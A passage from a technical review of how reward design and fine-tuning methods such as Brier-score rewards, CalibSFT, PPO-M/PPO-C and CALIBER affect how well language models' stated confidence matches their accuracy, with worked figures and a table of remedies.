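where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. The second term is the answer's Brier score. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average of (c − y)² is (c − p)² + p(1 − p), so the average reward is

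p − (c − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (c − p)².

For any answer, the reward is highest when the stated confidence c equals p, the true chance that the answer is right. The reward is then p², so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating p as its confidence.

Suppose that, as far as the model can tell, the answer to the cookie problem is 6 with probability 0.6 and 3 with probability 0.4. Answering 6 with 60% confidence scores 0.36 on average, answering 6 with 90% confidence scores 0.27, and answering 3 with 40% confidence scores 0.16. A deliberately absurd answer with 0% confidence scores 0.

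Without the first term, the absurd answer would score better, because its Brier score is a perfect 0 and the honest answer's is 0.24. Damani and colleagues also show that not every proper scoring rule can replace the Brier score. Their proof requires a rule with bounded penalties, and the logarithmic score's penalties are unbounded. With that score, the honest 60% answer would earn 0.6 − 0.673 = −0.07, less than the absurd answer's 0.

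They trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions after removing none, one or both of the useful paragraphs from each. With a right-or-wrong reward, accuracy was 63.0%, ECE was 0.37 and AUROC was 0.50, so the model's confidence was close to 100% on every answer. With the new reward, accuracy was 62.1%, ECE was 0.03 and AUROC was 0.69.

The slope must have improved too. A constant confidence equal to the accuracy would have a Brier score of 0.621 × 0.379 = 0.235, and the model scored 0.21. A model can score lower than that constant only if its reliability slope is above 0.5.

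Most of the calibration gain over the right-or-wrong reward carried over to six other question sets, including GSM8K and CommonsenseQA. Average ECE on these sets was 0.21 with the new reward, 0.46 with the right-or-wrong reward and 0.40 before training. AUROC was 0.68, 0.50 and 0.54, respectively. Damani and colleagues caution that the model still sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers. Averaging the confidences from repeated analyses of the same answer helped only modestly because most of the analyses were similar.

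### Confidence that training rarely explores

A reward can only reinforce what a model already does sometimes. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled three models and found that fewer than 5% of their responses had a confidence below 50%. The paper also proves that the push towards a confidence value is proportional to how often the model states it. If a model should say 40% but does so only once in a thousand responses, a typical group of eight samples contains no such response to reward.

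Their results provide a rare measurement of sensitivity after this kind of training. They trained Qwen3-8B on maths with Damani and colleagues' reward. Its accuracy was 39.1 points lower on MinervaMath, a set of harder problems, than on MATH-500, but its mean confidence was only 9.7 points lower. The response slope between the two sets was therefore

β = 9.7 / 39.1 ≈ 0.25.

CalibSFT is meant to correct the slope by training the model on examples before the reinforcement learning. It samples 50 responses to each question and gives each response a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the response's own score, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the success rate on the cookie problem is 0.6, right answers get a target of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.3, and the average target is still 0.6. The training set has the same number of examples at each target value,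 so it covers the whole confidence scale evenly. For wrong responses, CalibSFT trains the model only on the confidence, not on the faulty reasoning.

After CalibSFT and the same reinforcement learning, accuracy was 90.4% on MATH-500 and 51.9% on MinervaMath, with ECE of 0.039 and 0.120. Mean confidence can differ from accuracy by at most the ECE, so it was at least 22.5 points lower on MinervaMath than on MATH-500, and the response slope was at least 0.59.

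Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with four other training methods. ReDoubt trains confidence only after the model has learned to answer. CoCA has the model state its confidence before its answer. DCPO uses a target that combines the success rate with the single answer's mark. C3RL rates confidence on a scale from 0 to 9. Each cell gives the result without CalibSFT, then with it.

| Method | Maths ECE | Maths AUROC | Other tasks ECE | Other tasks AUROC |
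|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues' reward | 0.14, 0.09 | 0.82, 0.86 | 0.31, 0.18 | 0.69, 0.71 |
| ReDoubt | 0.17, 0.14 | 0.81, 0.87 | 0.24, 0.19 | 0.70, 0.74 |
| CoCA | 0.20, 0.19 | 0.81, 0.86 | 0.24, 0.19 | 0.67, 0.71 |
| DCPO | 0.12, 0.10 | 0.78, 0.85 | 0.32, 0.17 | 0.68, 0.73 |
| C3RL | 0.28, 0.14 | 0.68, 0.80 | 0.48, 0.17 | 0.62, 0.63 |

The models were trained only on maths, so the last two columns measure transfer. Calibration transferred better than ranking on the multi-step questions of MuSiQue, where CalibSFT cut ECE from 0.15 to 0.06 with Damani and colleagues' reward but raised AUROC only from 0.66 to 0.68.

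CalibSFT isn't enough by itself. It raised ECE on GSM8K from 0.03 to 0.31, probably because it trained the model to express low confidence as often as high confidence, while the model solves nearly all GSM8K questions. Reinforcement learning brought the ECE back to 0.03. The method also takes a lot of computation, since the researchers generated more than 1.8 million responses to build the training data.

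*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports training Gemma 3 4B to state the share of correct answers among its own ten samples. The registered version kept only trivia questions whose most common answer was right, so nearly every target was 95%. With almost no low-confidence targets, AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509. A second, unregistered version used all the questions and reached 0.774.

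That second model stated almost nothing but 5% and 95%. Its 5% answers were right 22.3% of the time and its 95% answers 77.1%, so the reliability slope was

b = (77.1 − 22.3) / (95 − 5) = 0.61.

Training had fixed the ranking but left confidence over-sensitive, as measured by this slope. Rescaling can correct this by turning 5% into 22% and 95% into 77%. The ranking improvement carried over only partly to MMLU exam questions, where AUROC rose from 0.535 to 0.616, and accuracy on trivia fell by 7.5 points. The paper also reports an AUROC of 0.999 for the ten samples, but that signal appears to be the number of correct samples. Counting them requires the answer key, so this score isn't a fair target for a confidence method.

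SuffiCE, which trained confidence on MuSiQue questions with and without the necessary evidence, also gave the model examples of both success and failure.

### Training the probability of the answer token

Answer-token probabilities have an even narrower range. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* reports that on CommonsenseQA, each model gave its chosen option a probability above 0.99 in at least 97.6% of its samples. Its method therefore trains the token probabilities directly, pushing the answer token's probability towards 1 after a right answer and the probabilities of all K options towards 1/K after a wrong one.

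This lowered ECE on CommonsenseQA from 0.244 to 0.160 for the smallest of three Qwen3 models and from 0.148 to 0.106 for the largest. ECE also fell on OpenBookQA, which the models had not trained on. AUROC, which the paper reports only for the safe-or-unsafe tasks, was higher than with ordinary right-or-wrong training in all six comparisons.

However, the training target isn't a proper scoring rule. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the best token probability under this target is

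p + (1 − p)/K.

With five options and p = 0.5, the target is 0.6. A model that learned the target perfectly would have a response slope of 0.8 and would be overconfident whenever p was below 1. Rescaling after training should correct this.

### Preference training

Reward models trained on people's preferences tend to favour confident responses. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) propose two ways to remove this bias from PPO, a standard algorithm for training a model against a reward model.

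PPO-M retrains the reward model. The researchers add a random high or low confidence score to preferred and rejected responses, and the reward model learns to favour the high score on preferred responses and the low score on rejected ones. PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output. If r is the reward for the response without its confidence score, r̄ is a running average of past rewards and c is the confidence, the new reward is

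r + 2(r − r̄)(c − 0.5).

Under PPO-C, high confidence raises the reward of an above-average response and lowers that of a below-average one. Neither method needs an answer key. But PPO-C's reward is linear in the stated confidence, so the best confidence is always 100% or 0%, depending on whether the model expects an above-average reward. Under the Brier score, the best confidence can be an intermediate value such as 60%.

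On GSM8K, with Llama3-8B reasoning step by step, PPO-M lowered ECE by 6.44 points and raised accuracy by 2.73 points compared with PPO that used the same confidence prompts and the original reward model. Compared with plain PPO, it lowered ECE by 6.57 points and raised accuracy by 3.11 points.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with confidence prompts | 74.3% | 0.255 | 0.50 |
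| PPO-M | 77.0% | 0.191 | 0.55 |
| PPO-C | 76.4% | 0.155 | 0.56 |

The ranking remained close to chance. Assuming the model was overconfident throughout, PPO-M lowered its mean confidence only from 99.8% to 96.1%, and the rest of the fall in ECE came from higher accuracy.

When Leng and colleagues also tested the models without step-by-step reasoning, PPO-M's accuracy was only 11.9% and its ECE was 0.839, which implies a mean confidence of about 95.8%. Compared with the results with step-by-step reasoning, its accuracy fell by 65 points and its confidence by 0.3 points. PPO-C's accuracy fell by 66 points and its confidence by 1 point. This comparison changes the prompt rather than the questions, but confidence that barely moves when accuracy falls this far is a clear sign of under-sensitivity. PPO-M and PPO-C therefore lowered ECE on test sets that were not part of training, including CommonsenseQA,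 without making confidence usefully sensitive.

A related version for direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of responses without a separate reward model, improved the ranking more. On GSM8K, Mistral-7B's AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.72 and its ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.19.

### Separate confidences before and after reasoning

A single stated confidence can't match both the model's success rate on a question and the correctness of one particular answer. *CALIBER* trains two confidences, one before reasoning and one after the answer. Apart from a reward for the right format, the total reward is

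R = y + [1 − (c_before − p̂)²] + [1 − (c_after − y)²],

where p̂ is the share of correct answers among the model's samples for that question.

The first confidence is hard to train alongside the rest. All samples for a question share the same p̂, so their rewards for the first confidence differ very little, and the estimates collapsed to a few values. The researchers solved this by training the first confidence alone at the start, for the first 400 of 500 steps on a 7-billion-parameter model and the first 100 steps on a 30-billion-parameter model.

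On held-out maths problems, the smaller model's second confidence had an ECE of 0.028, compared with 0.059 for the best method that trained only one confidence. Its AUROC was 0.81, only slightly higher than the alternatives. For the larger model, a simplified version of CoCA had almost the same ECE as CALIBER (0.023 versus 0.022), but its AUROC was 0.51, compared with 0.80 for CALIBER. The model trained with simplified CoCA had in effect learned to give its average accuracy as its confidence on every problem.

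The paper doesn't give slopes, but they can be estimated from its figures for the larger model. With CALIBER, accuracy fell from 81.7% on the maths problems to 58.0% on GPQA's graduate science questions, and ECE was about 0.02 on both. The response slope between the two sets was therefore between about 0.80 and 1.20. If the model trained with right-or-wrong rewards was overconfident throughout, its mean confidence was above 99% on both sets and its slope was about zero. CALIBER's result is the best evidence among these training methods that sensitivity carried over to a new task. But it carried over less well to SimpleQA's hard factual questions, where accuracy was 4.9% and CALIBER's ECE was 0.40. The response slope from maths to SimpleQA was only about 0.5.

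The researchers also swapped the two targets. On maths, the smaller model did about as well with the targets swapped. On GPQA, trivia and SimpleQA, swapping them raised both models' ECE, and the larger model's ECE on GPQA rose from 0.025 to 0.143. Matching each confidence to its proper target therefore seems to matter most on unfamiliar questions.

### Choosing a remedy

| Symptom | Remedy | Cost |
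|---|---|---|
| Good AUROC within the task, but the slope or intercept is off | Platt scaling, or the fitted line if the model often states 100% | Marked answers from the same task, no extra calls |
| Slope below 1 that rises when the evaluator averages repeated confidences | Keep averaging | Several confidence requests per answer |
| Different slopes or intercepts on different tasks | A separate correction for each task | Marked answers from every task |
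| Nearly constant confidence, no access to the weights | Agreement between samples, or DINCO | About 5 to 20 solutions, or about 10 calls |
| Confidence too high everywhere, no marked answers from the task | Step-by-step reasoning and scored practice | 50 calls once, then longer prompts |
| Samples agree on wrong answers | Reworded versions of the problem, or a trained confidence | About 7 solutions, or training |
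| Nearly constant confidence, access to the weights | Examples across the whole confidence scale, then a reward with a Brier term | Many samples per training question, plus training |
| One confidence has to serve both before and after solving | Two confidences with separate targets | Training |

After applying any remedy, the evaluator should rerun the slope test on questions that were not used to fit or choose it. Corrected confidence from Platt scaling always has a logistic slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 on the answers used for fitting, so a perfect result on those answers is not evidence that the correction works on others. The new questions should include some as long and as hard as any the model will get in use, and the evaluator should compute a separate slope for each task. After any training, the evaluator should also fit a new correction, because the model's accuracy and confidence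 will both have changed.
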